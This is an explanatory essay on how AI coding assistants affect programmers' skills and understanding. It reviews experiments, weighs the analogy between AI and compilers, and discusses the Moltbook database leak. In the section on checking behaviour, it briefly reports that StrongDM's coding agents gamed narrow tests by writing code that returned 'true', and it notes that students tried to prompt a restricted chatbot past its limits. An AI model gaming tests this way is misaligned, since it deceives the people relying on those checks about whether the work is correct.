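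The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The averages were about three quarters of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 0.738). If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01).

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Shen and Tamkin report a difference between the averages of 4.15 points out of 27 and describe it as 17%, but 4.15 is 15.4% of 27. The 17% isn't the relative drop either. Anthropic's chart shows an average of about 65% for the group without AI, and a fall from there to 50% is about 15 percentage points, or nearly a quarter in relative terms. The real gap is therefore probably about 15 percentage points, although several later papers repeat the 17%. The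 correction is too small to change the conclusion.

AI saved only about two minutes on average, a difference that was not statistically significant, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group had been significantly faster because those without AI kept getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin wanted to measure how well people learned Trio, so they added syntax hints for the main trial. The hints made the test of learning cleaner but removed some of the work on which AI would have saved time.

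The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learn to debug by running into errors. The typical participant without AI hit three errors, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Fixing some of these errors, such as a missing `await`, required understanding how Trio runs its jobs. Bainbridge would have expected this result, but the explanation is still a guess, and Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare scores by question type.

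### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the participants' screen recordings and sorted those who had AI into six groups by how they used it.

| What people did | People | Average time, minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
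| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions and ended up having the AI write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI check or fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, slightly more than the people who had no AI. The twelve in the bottom three averaged 33%. Nearly all the harm in the trial was therefore in half of the AI group, but this does not prove that the other half had found the safe way to use an assistant.

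But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and their choice may reflect what they already knew. Someone who half understands asynchronous programming can ask a good question about it, and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. Someone who is lost is more likely to paste in the error message, and the people who had the AI fix their code repeatedly were both the slowest and the lowest scorers, as one would expect if they were struggling from the start. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average score of two people. Anthropic accepts that the patterns do not show what caused the scores.

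Typing out the AI's code by hand took longer than pasting it and didn't noticeably improve the scores. So if effort protects learning, it must be the effort of working something out.

### Recognising and repairing one's own program

The quiz on Trio tested knowledge of a library, but the clerk with the reminder program only needs to understand one program well enough to repair it. Several studies in 2026 tested whether people understood code they had just produced with AI.

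In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web page for a game like noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half used a coding agent based on GPT-4.1, which edited their files directly. The rest had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the program themselves. The students then answered questions about their own programs, seeing only the code snippets included in the questions.

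| Question about the student's own program | With the agent | With the restricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would get half of the first type of question right, so the agent users could barely recognise their own code. But recognising code depends mostly on memory. The last type comes closest to testing explanatory knowledge, because it asks people to predict how the program will behave, and the agent users did just as well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent learn how their website behaves even if they don't learn the code.

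Next, the students had 20 minutes to add a reset button, coloured symbols and a new way to win. Everyone used the restricted chatbot. The former agent users understood their code less well but did about as well as the others, probably because their programs were more complete to begin with. Someone who gets good code from an agent may therefore be no worse off, at least for a small change, than someone who understands a worse program. The experiment can't show how either group would compare with people who had no AI, because the chatbot users had some AI help too.

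In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested more directly how well people find errors in code. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chat. The researchers then planted errors in both, such as an off-by-one number or a reversed condition. On average, people found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and took 20% less time. People who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well.

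These differences are much smaller than the one in the Trio trial, and two smaller studies that Oertel and colleagues cite, with 15 and 21 developers, found no clear difference in comprehension. The tasks were also very short. A person can work out what a single function does by reading it, whoever wrote it. That is harder with a program of fifty files, where remembering why the code was written as it was would presumably help more.

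Even experienced developers can end up with working code they can't explain. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use the agent GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar web application. For eight of them, success and understanding went together. One of the other two passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, while the other passed few and explained it well. The groups that most often asked the agent to check its work also spent the least time testing it themselves. Ten people are too few to estimate how common these patterns are.

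### Who asks for help

When people choose how much to use AI, researchers can't easily tell whether AI weakened people's skills or whether people with weaker skills used it more. This selection problem affects the six patterns in the Trio trial, and it is easier to see in an experiment with simpler tasks.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone in the first and last rounds. In the 20-minute round between them, some people had no help, while others could click a button to learn where one object belonged. Each click deducted a fraction of a point, and the researchers randomly assigned some people a smaller deduction than others.

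In the last round, people who had never asked for help placed 3.86 objects correctly per minute, and people who had asked placed 3.42. Of the 82 people who could have asked, 33 never did, and they may have been the ones who found the puzzles easy, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that AI did harm.

The randomized part of the experiment avoids this problem, and the effect was weaker. From the first round to the last, people with no help improved by 1.95 objects per minute, people with expensive help by 1.66 and people with cheap help by 1.32. The difference between no help and cheap help is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. In the last round all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had previously had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had had none.

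Wu and colleagues also found that the number of times people asked for help did not predict how much they improved, after controlling for initial ability and independent effort. How much of their time they spent on a puzzle before asking did predict improvement. That is a plausible sign of learning, but it has the same weakness, since people chose how long to persist.

Yao's (2026) study of competitive programmers, *When the Scaffold Stays On*, covers a far longer period and has an even harder selection problem. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where people practise programming problems and earn ratings in contests. Yao could not see who used AI, so looked for possible signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries.

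After ChatGPT's release, users whose practice showed these traces one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference of only about 6% of the average gain. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among newer users who reached the main university contest, a bigger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with higher team scores, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

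Yao's explanation is that some people use AI instead of practising while others use it to practise better, and that only the second group gets through the qualifying rounds. This may well be right, but people who practise on problems that are too easy would also solve them at the first attempt and improve slowly, even without AI. The timing of the traces also doesn't closely match the release of Copilot or ChatGPT. The study is better evidence that AI-style practice is compatible with great skill than that it holds ordinary users back.

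### When help does harm

The cleanest comparison comes from school mathematics, because researchers there decided what kind of help each student got. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of such experiments, describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Students who could use an ordinary GPT-4 chat did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken unaided. Another group used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and their exam scores were not detectably lower.

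The same model did detectable harm in only one of its two forms. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both groups were learning very fast.

In the experiments Fan reviews, the effect of AI on people's later unaided work ranges from clearly negative to clearly positive. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI help made people worse at later unaided work, especially those who asked it for solutions. In another trial, 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

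By contrast, Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants access to an assistant, and those participants did better than the rest on a supervised test taken without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had the assistant explain concepts gained the most, while people who had it write text for them lost their gains once they had to work alone. In a trial with 968 people, participants practised responding to others with empathy while an AI system judged their attempts and advised them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

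Fan thinks the important factor is who does the thinking, which is separate from the kind of help the system offers. One student may click through hints without thinking, while another may check every line of a full solution. Researchers can randomly assign who gets hints, but they can't randomly assign who does the thinking, so the results of the experiments in the review fit Fan's idea well but do not prove it.

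The same assistant can be harmless for one person and harmful for another, partly because of what its help replaces. It does little harm when it replaces work people can already do or will never need to do, such as looking up how to format text, but much more when it replaces a step that would have taught them something they need later. For example, a clerk loses almost nothing by letting AI type out the instructions for a program that texts reminders. But if the clerk never asks in what order the program does things, they will not know that a failed backup can stop the texts.

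### What programmers say about themselves

Programmers worry about losing skill and understanding. For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Jahan, Alam and colleagues surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh and interviewed 20 of them. Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts in a program create for whoever changes it later. In the survey, 73% agreed that working with AI may harm collaboration, learning or the growth of skills, the highest agreement for any of the ten risks listed. The questions about experience are more useful, because it is easy to agree that something "may" do harm. In response to those questions, 58% reported that people relied too much on AI's solutions, and 55% that teams shared less knowledge.

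Of the 20 people interviewed, 16 had struggled to find out why some AI-written code was the way it was. Seven of the 16 blamed missing comments or documentation. Programmers had that trouble long before AI, but they could sometimes ask the person who wrote the code. One survey respondent said that after an AI system added functions nobody had asked for, "we lost the implementation knowledge".

Other answers in the same survey were more encouraging. About 90% of respondents said they regularly checked AI-written code. When Jahan and colleagues asked for an example of AI improving their work, 25 of the 118 people who gave a usable answer said it had helped them understand code. An assistant that explains code line by line helps people who have to repair code someone else wrote, and experiments that test people without the assistant don't measure this benefit.

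People's reports about their own understanding can also be informative. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the students who used the agent rated their understanding lower than the chatbot users did, and students' ratings matched their test results fairly well. Panko, by contrast, found that people who build spreadsheets were overconfident. The agent users still preferred the agent, and one student asked what the point was of learning all this "when the AI can build it out for you".

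Vibe coders without a programming background may be even less interested in learning. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers were less likely than novice programmers to say they used vibe coding to learn or explore. Unlike the novices, who want to become programmers, the non-developers mostly want a working program. That is sensible for a clerk until something goes wrong that they don't know how to fix, such as a full disk.

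### Short tests and older assistants

Almost every experiment here measured understanding on the same day that people acquired it. Anthropic says the Trio trial leaves open whether a quiz taken minutes after a task predicts skill months later. An hour-long trial can't show whether the people who did badly would have caught up the first time they used Trio for real work, or whether the gap would have widened with each new library they let an assistant handle.

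There is very little evidence about experienced people over long periods. Yao describes an experiment in which practising patent lawyers used AI for three months and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had not used AI. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them scored either well or poorly, as if AI had taught some of them and done the work for others. The senior lawyers' results are encouraging for experts, but three months is short compared with AccComp's seven years, and the lawyers were not programmers.

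The assistants in these trials were also far weaker than those of late 2026. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Oertel and colleagues used a small model they could run on their own machines. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because an agent leaves the user even less to do. The students who could hardly recognise their own code are an early sign that this may be right.

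Better agents also make some of the missing skills less important. A test without AI measures skills that people need only when the AI is absent, has failed or is wrong without anyone noticing. If an agent can find a missing `await` in seconds, a programmer who can't find it will get into trouble less often than you would expect from the quiz scores, though we can't tell from the trials how often that happens.

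### Remedies, tested and untested

The simplest advice is to ask the AI for explanations. People who did so scored well in the Trio trial and in Contractor and Reyes's, but they had chosen to ask, so asking may not be why they scored well. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64% on the questions about their code, the lowest of any group. The nine who told the agent in technical terms what to write averaged 74%. The low score may reflect that reading an explanation takes much less work than producing one, but six students are too few to settle anything, and they may have asked because they were confused.

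Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, had 78 novices build a web application for choosing college courses. Some worked without AI, some used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and the rest used Claude but had to explain in their own words how its code worked before they could add it to their program. A second AI system marked each explanation. If the explanation was too shallow, the system asked guiding questions and the person tried again.

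Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and put a bug in each participant's program. A course a user chose would appear on screen but vanish when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

| Group of 26 | Average time to build, minutes | Automated tests passed | People who repaired the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88 | 65% | 18 (69%) |
| AI without restrictions | 48 | 92% | 6 (23%) |
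| AI, with explanations required | 65 | 89% | 16 (62%) |

Of these experiments, this one is closest to the clerk's situation. Compared with the unrestricted group, people who had to explain the code took about a third longer, but nearly three times as many could make the repair. They still finished well ahead of those without AI. At first, 72% of them found the requirement annoying.

The people who had to explain their code had to say how it handled "state updates", which are changes to the data the program keeps track of, and Sankaranarayanan planted the fault in that part of the program. They had therefore rehearsed the topic of the test, perhaps several times, and might have done less well on a fault somewhere else. The experiment should be repeated with a fault that the questions do not point to. The group without AI also had less complete programs to repair, so its 69% is not strictly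 comparable. The participants were novices working with a model that is now well out of date.

Bastani and colleagues ran a larger trial of tutors that withhold answers. These tutors avoided the harm that the ordinary chatbot did, but the trial was in school mathematics, where the students were there to learn and somebody else had chosen the tool. An office worker who gets a hint instead of a program can open a different chatbot. Several students using Balepur and colleagues' restricted chatbot tried to prompt it into ignoring its restrictions.

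Withholding direct feedback can also go too far. In a semester-long trial that Fan describes, students who got direct feedback were much more likely to revise their work than students who got only prompts to reflect, and students who got both revised most. Novices often did not know what to do with a question when they needed an instruction.

A gentler approach is to let the agent do the work and teach the user about it afterwards. Mehra, Suri and colleagues built a prototype of this at the consulting firm Accenture, described in *Agents That Teach* (2026). It reads a coding agent's account of each change and picks out a concept the programmer may not know, such as why a program should wait longer after each failed attempt to reach a server. It then queues a question about the concept. A programmer who answers badly gets a short lesson and later a second question.

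Mehra and colleagues have planned studies with users but not yet run them, so nobody knows whether people learn from the tool. The programmer decides when to open its queue, which keeps the tool from interrupting but makes it easy to ignore. AccComp's accountants rarely used their help function.

Assessments without AI can show who has learned, though they don't teach anything by themselves. Yao argues that practice records no longer show this, because two people can hand in the same polished work when only one of them understands it. Yao cites a committee at MIT that suggested letting students use AI freely on assignments in courses where the main assessment bans it. An employer could do something similar by planting a few errors in a program, as Oertel and colleagues did, and asking the person responsible for the program to find them.

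Knowing that a test is coming might also change how people work. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments in which people who relied on an external aid remembered less afterwards, but the loss almost disappeared when they knew in advance that their memory would be tested. Advance notice may not always help this much. Participants in the Trio trial knew that a quiz would follow, and those with AI still did worse. However, participants were also working under time pressure for a flat fee, with instructions to finish as fast as they could. One wrote afterwards that they had wanted to understand Trio much better but held back because they knew there wouldn't be time.

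## Does prompting differ from using a compiler?

Most of these experiments treat it as a loss when people can't explain the programs they have made. But professional programmers can't fully explain how theirs work either. They write in a language such as C or Java, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that a machine can carry out. Few of them could say how the compiler does this or how the operating system runs the result, yet software has flourished. If AI is just another kind of compiler, vibe coders may have little to worry about.

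### How programmers came to trust FORTRAN

Before 1954 almost all programmers wrote machine instructions, or assembly language, which gives each instruction a short name. To work out someone's wages, a programmer wrote one instruction to fetch the hours, another to multiply them by the rate, and a third to store the answer. In FORTRAN, which IBM released for its 704 computer in April 1957, the programmer wrote `PAY = HOURS * RATE` and the compiler produced the instructions.

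John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that most of the future customers who heard his team's plans did not believe a machine could write efficient programs. They had some reason to doubt it, because earlier "automatic programming" systems made the computer run five or ten times slower, and enthusiasts had advertised some of them as having "almost human abilities" to understand what the user needed. Pride was another reason. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus calls the programmers of the time a "priesthood" who welcomed help with drudgery but reacted with "hostility and derision" to plans to let ordinary people program.

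FORTRAN won over most doubters within about a year. In April 1958, over half of 26 sites with an IBM 704 were using FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. According to the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* from a later conference, it came to be used for virtually all the computing at General Motors' research laboratories. Backus attributed its rapid acceptance mainly to economics. A computing centre spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time.

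In *Coding agents as the new compilers*, Dash (2026) remembers experienced coders who at first read the assembly code their tools produced to see if they liked it, but eventually stopped looking. Dash thinks programmers may come to treat AI-written code the same way.

### The argument in steps

The objection to the deskilling worry then runs as follows:

1. Compilers and operating systems hid most of the machine, and most programmers stopped understanding what lay underneath.
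2. Software did not suffer. Programmers used the time they saved to attempt more ambitious programs.
3. A person who asks an AI system for a program hides one more layer, the code, in the same way.
4. Most people can therefore stop understanding code without software suffering.

History supports the argument's claim about compilers. According to Shostack + Friends Blog, the only people who can still think in machine code work on compilers, related system software and chips, or look for security holes to exploit. The claim that AI hides the code "in the same way" is doubtful, though some people accept it outright. Haldar, in *LLMs are compilers*, describes AI as a compiler from English. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of the field, calls a model that writes code "the ultimate compiler front-end". The front end is the part of a compiler that reads what the programmer wrote.

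The 1950s sceptics doubted that the compiler's programs would be fast enough, which anyone could settle with a clock. The doubt about AI is whether the program does what the user meant, and that is harder to measure. Programmers could safely ignore what a compiler did with their code because of four conditions:

- **Specification.** The language has a written definition, so `HOURS * RATE` means multiplication whichever instructions the compiler chooses.
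- **Repeatability.** The same input gives the same result.
- **Reliability.** The compiler is rarely wrong.
- **Outside maintenance.** Someone else understands the compiler and repairs it.

### What a request leaves open

The clerk's reminder program runs every weekday evening and texts the next day's patients. If "next day" means tomorrow's date, the program looks for Saturday's patients on Friday, and patients with Monday appointments never get a text. If it means the next working day, Monday's patients get a text on Friday. The clerk didn't specify which, so the AI system has to choose.

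The programmer Alperen Keles argues that this would be a problem even with an AI system that never made a mistake in the usual sense. Many different programs could satisfy a request for a note-taking app, a vast number of them. The AI system picks one, which means it decides how to store the notes, how to handle errors and how secure to make the app. Compilers also make decisions for the programmer, such as where in memory to put each instruction, but the language's definition limits those decisions, mostly to ones that don't change the program's result.

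Long before anyone could program in English, Dijkstra (1979) argued in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* that people were wrong to see formal notation as a burden. Its few simple rules exclude all sorts of nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He thought Greek mathematics got stuck because the Greeks worked in words and pictures, whereas symbols now let schoolchildren do what once took genius. He argued that our own language feels natural because we can easily use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also doubted that giving the machine more of the work would leave less for the person, because the two would have more trouble communicating.

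Dijkstra suspected that machines people could program in Dutch or English would be as hard to build as to use. Engineers have now built them, and for a first draft they are very easy to use. He also had in mind a machine that carries out foolish instructions without comment, whereas an AI system can ask the clerk about a missing detail, such as what should happen on Fridays. His objection still holds when the system doesn't ask. Shostack + Friends Blog makes a related point about older programming languages that imitated English. They never let just anyone program, probably because the grammar was less of an obstacle than thinking through the steps and the unusual cases.

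### A different program each time

A compiler with the same settings normally turns the same program into the same instructions every time. An AI system given the clerk's request twice may well write two different programs, only one of which texts Monday's patients. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* argued that this variation meant AI could not serve as an abstraction layer, because nobody can maintain or debug software that changes whenever they work on it. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, says the same variation is why nobody can certify an AI system as they certified older code generators.

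Variation matters less than this suggests, because the AI system writes the clerk's program once and the saved code then runs the same way every evening. Different code is also harmless if it does the same job. The FORTRAN compiler might turn a statement into many instructions in one program and none in another, but the results were still right.

The trouble starts when somebody wants to change the program. A FORTRAN programmer who wants to add overtime pay edits the FORTRAN and compiles it again. The programmer can discard the old machine instructions because the FORTRAN contains every decision that affects the answer. The clerk's request doesn't contain all those decisions, so if the clerk threw away the code and asked again with one extra sentence, the new program might treat Mondays differently. The clerk therefore keeps the code and asks an agent to alter it, which is like throwing away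 the FORTRAN and patching the machine instructions. The practice now has to maintain code that nobody there has read.

### Errors, and who corrects them

All the major compilers have bugs too, as Eline (2026) points out in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*. A testing tool called Csmith found many bugs in C compilers, though none in the part of the CompCert compiler that its developers had mathematically proved correct. But compiler bugs are rare enough that when a program goes wrong, programmers nearly always suspect their own code first.

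AI-written code has not earned that much trust. Martin (2026) has stopped reading it, yet accepts in *Human PR Review Is Next* that most first attempts contain bugs. Better models will probably improve reliability more than the other three conditions, and an AI system can already check its own work several times at little cost.

Maintenance is a bigger difference. When FORTRAN's customers found a fault in 1957, they phoned or telegraphed Hal Stern at IBM. He passed the problem to whoever had written that section of the compiler, then sent correction cards to every site. The compiler's output often astonished the team, but Backus recalls that one of them could always explain it. Eline thinks this kind of upkeep matters more than freedom from bugs. A compiler's maintainers can find the faulty lines, repair them, and add a test to keep the fault from returning. Nobody can reliably do the same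 to an AI model, whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers learned in training.

AI companies release better models, but a new model doesn't automatically repair the programs that an old one wrote. A popular compiler also has so many users that somebody else has probably already reported a given fault. Only one medical practice uses the clerk's program, and no supplier is responsible for it. The fault that stops the texts when the disk is full will remain until someone at the practice runs into it.

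People can also lose knowledge of older layers. In *The Last Solo Programmers*, on BLOG@CACM, the computer scientist Carlos Baquero gives the example of COBOL, an early business programming language. Much COBOL code is still in use, and Baquero warns that skills often disappear faster than the systems that depend on them.

### When a hidden layer shows through

People sometimes have to learn what is underneath a layer even when it meets all four conditions. With SQL, for example, people specify which records they want, and the database software determines how to find them.

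Suppose the medical practice wants a list of appointments that patients missed and never rebooked. For each appointment, the database must look for a later one by the same patient. If it has no quick way of finding a patient's appointments, it may read the whole table every time. With 1,000 appointments, that takes a million comparisons (1,000 × 1,000). At ten million comparisons a second, the list appears in a tenth of a second. When the table grows to 100,000 appointments, the same query takes ten billion comparisons and nearly 17 minutes.

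The usual remedy is an index, a sorted list much like the index of a book. Because the list is sorted, each step of a search can halve the entries that remain, so finding one patient among 100,000 takes about 17 steps. The whole query then takes about 1.7 million steps and finishes in well under a second. The query was correct all along, and its wording doesn't have to change, but someone who knows only what it means can't tell why it became slow.

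The programmer Joel Spolsky named this problem in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002): "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." He had seen SQL queries that ran thousands of times slower than others with the same meaning. He argued that the only competent way to deal with a leak is to learn how the abstraction works and what it hides. Tools that write code therefore "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". He thought it was getting harder to become a proficient programmer even as the tools improved.

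Tsai (2002), in *Leaky Abstractions*, replied that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification, and can't fail. When something goes wrong, either somebody implemented the abstraction badly or the programmer chose the wrong one. By that reasoning SQL isn't at fault, because it doesn't guarantee speed, but the practice still waits 17 minutes. Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* accepts that all abstractions leak and asks whether programmers are better off with them than without, as they plainly are with SQL.

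Leaks slightly weaken the argument from compilers, because they forced some programmers to keep learning about lower layers. Every layer leaks, so leaks alone don't make prompting different. Prompting differs in how much help is available. Someone with a slow query can check a manual, use a tool that shows how the database carried it out, or ask one of the many other people who use the same database. The clerk's request produces a program that exists nowhere else, so the clerk can learn about it only by studying it or having an AI system do so.

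### Checking behaviour instead of reading code

Some developers now argue that nobody has to read AI-generated code if there is another way to check it. In *Stop Reading AI-Generated Code. Start Verifying It*, choutos (2026) says the right question is whether you have enough evidence that the code is correct, and that reading it is only one way to get that evidence.

The AI team at the software company StrongDM took this further than most. Its rules, set out in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), forbid people to write or review code. The team first relied on ordinary tests, but its agents soon began taking shortcuts, such as writing code that returned "true" to pass a narrow test. So the team wrote "scenarios" describing something a user would do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase so that the agents could not rewrite them to match the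 code. It then estimated what fraction of the runs would satisfy the user. It also built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs, on which it could run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures too dangerous to cause on the real services.

Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, was struck that the team was building security software this way, and doubted whether many firms could afford it. The team recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. McCarthy gives no failure rates, so it is hard to know how well the method works. One of the team's releases comes close to the compiler model: it contains no code, only three documents specifying a program, which users give to their own coding agent.

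Martin works alone and more cheaply. For a service that reports live American football scores, Martin would check whether the scores match the game, whether answers arrive within 200 milliseconds and whether any passwords leak. Several AI models review the code, because a model reviewing its own work has the same blind spots it had when writing it. Martin still writes the requirements and tries out the program personally, because the reviewers "can still all agree on the wrong thing" if the specification is wrong.

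Checks like these can make up for a good deal of unreliability. They also make variation less of a problem, because a team can repeat them on each new version. But they cover only the situations that a person or an AI system included. The clerk's reminder program will work if tested on a Tuesday, and the disk takes 150 evenings to fill, so a quick test could miss both problems.

Reading code is not a very good safeguard either. Osmani reports that Anthropic estimated automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Many of those bugs had presumably got past human reviewers. People also learn from reading each other's code. When Microsoft researchers sorted 570 review comments in 2013, only 14% were about defects, and much of the rest was about teaching, sharing context and suggesting better approaches. A firm that stops reading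 code may therefore find it easier to replace the bug-catching than the explanatory knowledge its staff gained from reading it.

Osmani, who helps build an AI coding tool, expects people in every industry to stop reading most code line by line as they find other reasons to trust what they ship. But *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) also describes a team that let agents work for about four months without reading their code and ended up debugging it painstakingly by hand. Osmani would leave agents unsupervised only where checking their work takes little effort, happens often and is hard to fake.

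Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, is more sceptical, but agrees that people can leave the code unread in personal software, prototypes and throwaway automation, where a mistake does little harm. Ewerlöf lists healthcare among the fields where a mistake does too much harm. The clerk's program is home-made automation in a medical practice, so it arguably belongs on both lists, and the practice would have to decide how much a missed appointment matters.

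### Repairs, proofs and what the user wanted

AI systems can do some of the missing maintenance. A coding agent can read, explain and repair a program it has never seen, even if an older model wrote it. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, the developer pragdave advises people never to have AI write code they could not have written themselves, because they can't tell whether it is correct. That seems too strict when an agent can help check the code. A similar rule in 1957 would have kept many of the engineers and scientists FORTRAN was meant for from using it, because they could not have written the machine instructions themselves.

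Unlike IBM, an agent doesn't send out corrections by itself. Somebody has to notice a fault and ask for a fix, or think to have an agent check the program every morning. The agent also needs information about what the program was supposed to do. If it finds that Monday's patients never get a text, the code won't show whether this is a mistake or a deliberate choice, perhaps made because the receptionist phones them.

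Machine-checked proofs can restore more of what a compiler offers. In *Djinnlang* (2026), an experimental language, the programmer writes only a specification of what each function must do, and the system requires a proof that the specification is unambiguous. An AI system then writes the code along with a proof that it meets the specification, and another program checks the proof. This restores specification and reliability, so nobody needs to read the code. The AI system can rewrite the code from the specification at any time, and the variation is harmless because every version must give the same answers. Programmers can keep the specification instead of the code, which removes much of the need for code maintenance. Having AI write the proofs is still expensive.

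But the clerk could not use it. *Djinnlang* concludes that when specifications are this exact, the difference between a specification language and a programming language essentially disappears. The user is then back to writing the formal notation that Dijkstra recommended. An AI system could translate the clerk's English into a formal specification, but it would have to decide what "next day" means, and a proof would confirm only that the code follows that decision. A proof about which patients get a text also doesn't cover a full disk unless the specification mentions disk space.

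Compilers don't check whether the programmer has asked for the right thing. A FORTRAN programmer could have forgotten about Mondays as easily as the clerk did. But that programmer would have had to write something like `DAY + 1`, and might have stopped to wonder what happened on Fridays. Keles thinks people lose these chances to stop and think when AI makes the decisions for them, and expects specifying and verifying software to become the core skill. Much of that skill is knowledge of the work rather than of code. The clerk knows better than any programmer which days the practice is open, and could answer in a few seconds if the AI system asked.

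## How software fails when nobody can explain it

If the AI system never asks the clerk which days the practice is open, the reminder program goes into use with a mistake in it. A program can also go wrong later, when someone changes it without knowing why it works the way it does. Either fault does more damage if the AI system can't repair it or isn't available when somebody needs it.

### A fault that was there from the start

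Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. It became widely known at the end of January 2026, and its founder announced that AI had written all of its code. *Hacking Moltbook* reports that researchers from Wiz, a security company, browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found within minutes that they could read and change its entire database.

Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a service that runs databases for other people's websites. A visitor's browser needs a key to fetch the data, so the key is in the web page's code, where anyone can find it. This is normal, and it is safe if the developer has also switched on row-level security, a set of rules about which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules. Anyone with the key could get 1.5 million login tokens, which could be used to take over any agent's account, along with 35,000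 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts.

The founder could have used the site every day without noticing the fault, because the pages loaded and the agents posted. The fault shows only when someone queries the database directly for other people's records, which an ordinary user has no reason to do. A person who knew why the key was public would have known to check the database's access rules.

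Moltbook's team repaired the fault quickly once somebody had explained it. Wiz reported it at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and the last of four rounds of fixes was in place just under three hours later. The first round secured three tables of data, but the researchers then found that more tables were open and that strangers could still edit posts. Wiz considers such repeated fixes common on new platforms. They are also what one would expect if the team was fixing each problem as somebody pointed it out, without clearly understanding the whole database.

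Trained programmers also leave databases open. Wiz compares Moltbook's fault to an earlier leak it found at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with many programmers. The Moltbook case therefore doesn't prove that a professional would have avoided the mistake, though Wiz says that keys and passwords often end up in the visible code of vibe-coded sites. Wiz suggests that AI systems could turn on row-level security by default. That would protect people who have never heard of it, much as renaming *MARCH1* protected geneticists who didn't know how Excel stores dates.

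### A change that breaks a design nobody remembers

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called a theory, and that the code is secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain how the program relates to the work it is for, say why each part is the way it is, and see how to fit in a change. Naur thought documents could not pass all of this on, because to change a program well, a programmer has to recognise that a new request resembles something the program already does, and nobody can write down rules for that.

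One of his examples was a compiler. The group that wrote it gave a second group the annotated code, full documentation and personal advice to help them extend it. In several important cases, the second group still proposed patches that ignored what the design could already do and would have ruined its simplicity. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the design. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without the first group's help, the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

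Naur wrote that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and giving useful results, and people notice only when they need to change it. A vibe-coded program may be dead in this sense from its first day, because nobody ever held its theory.

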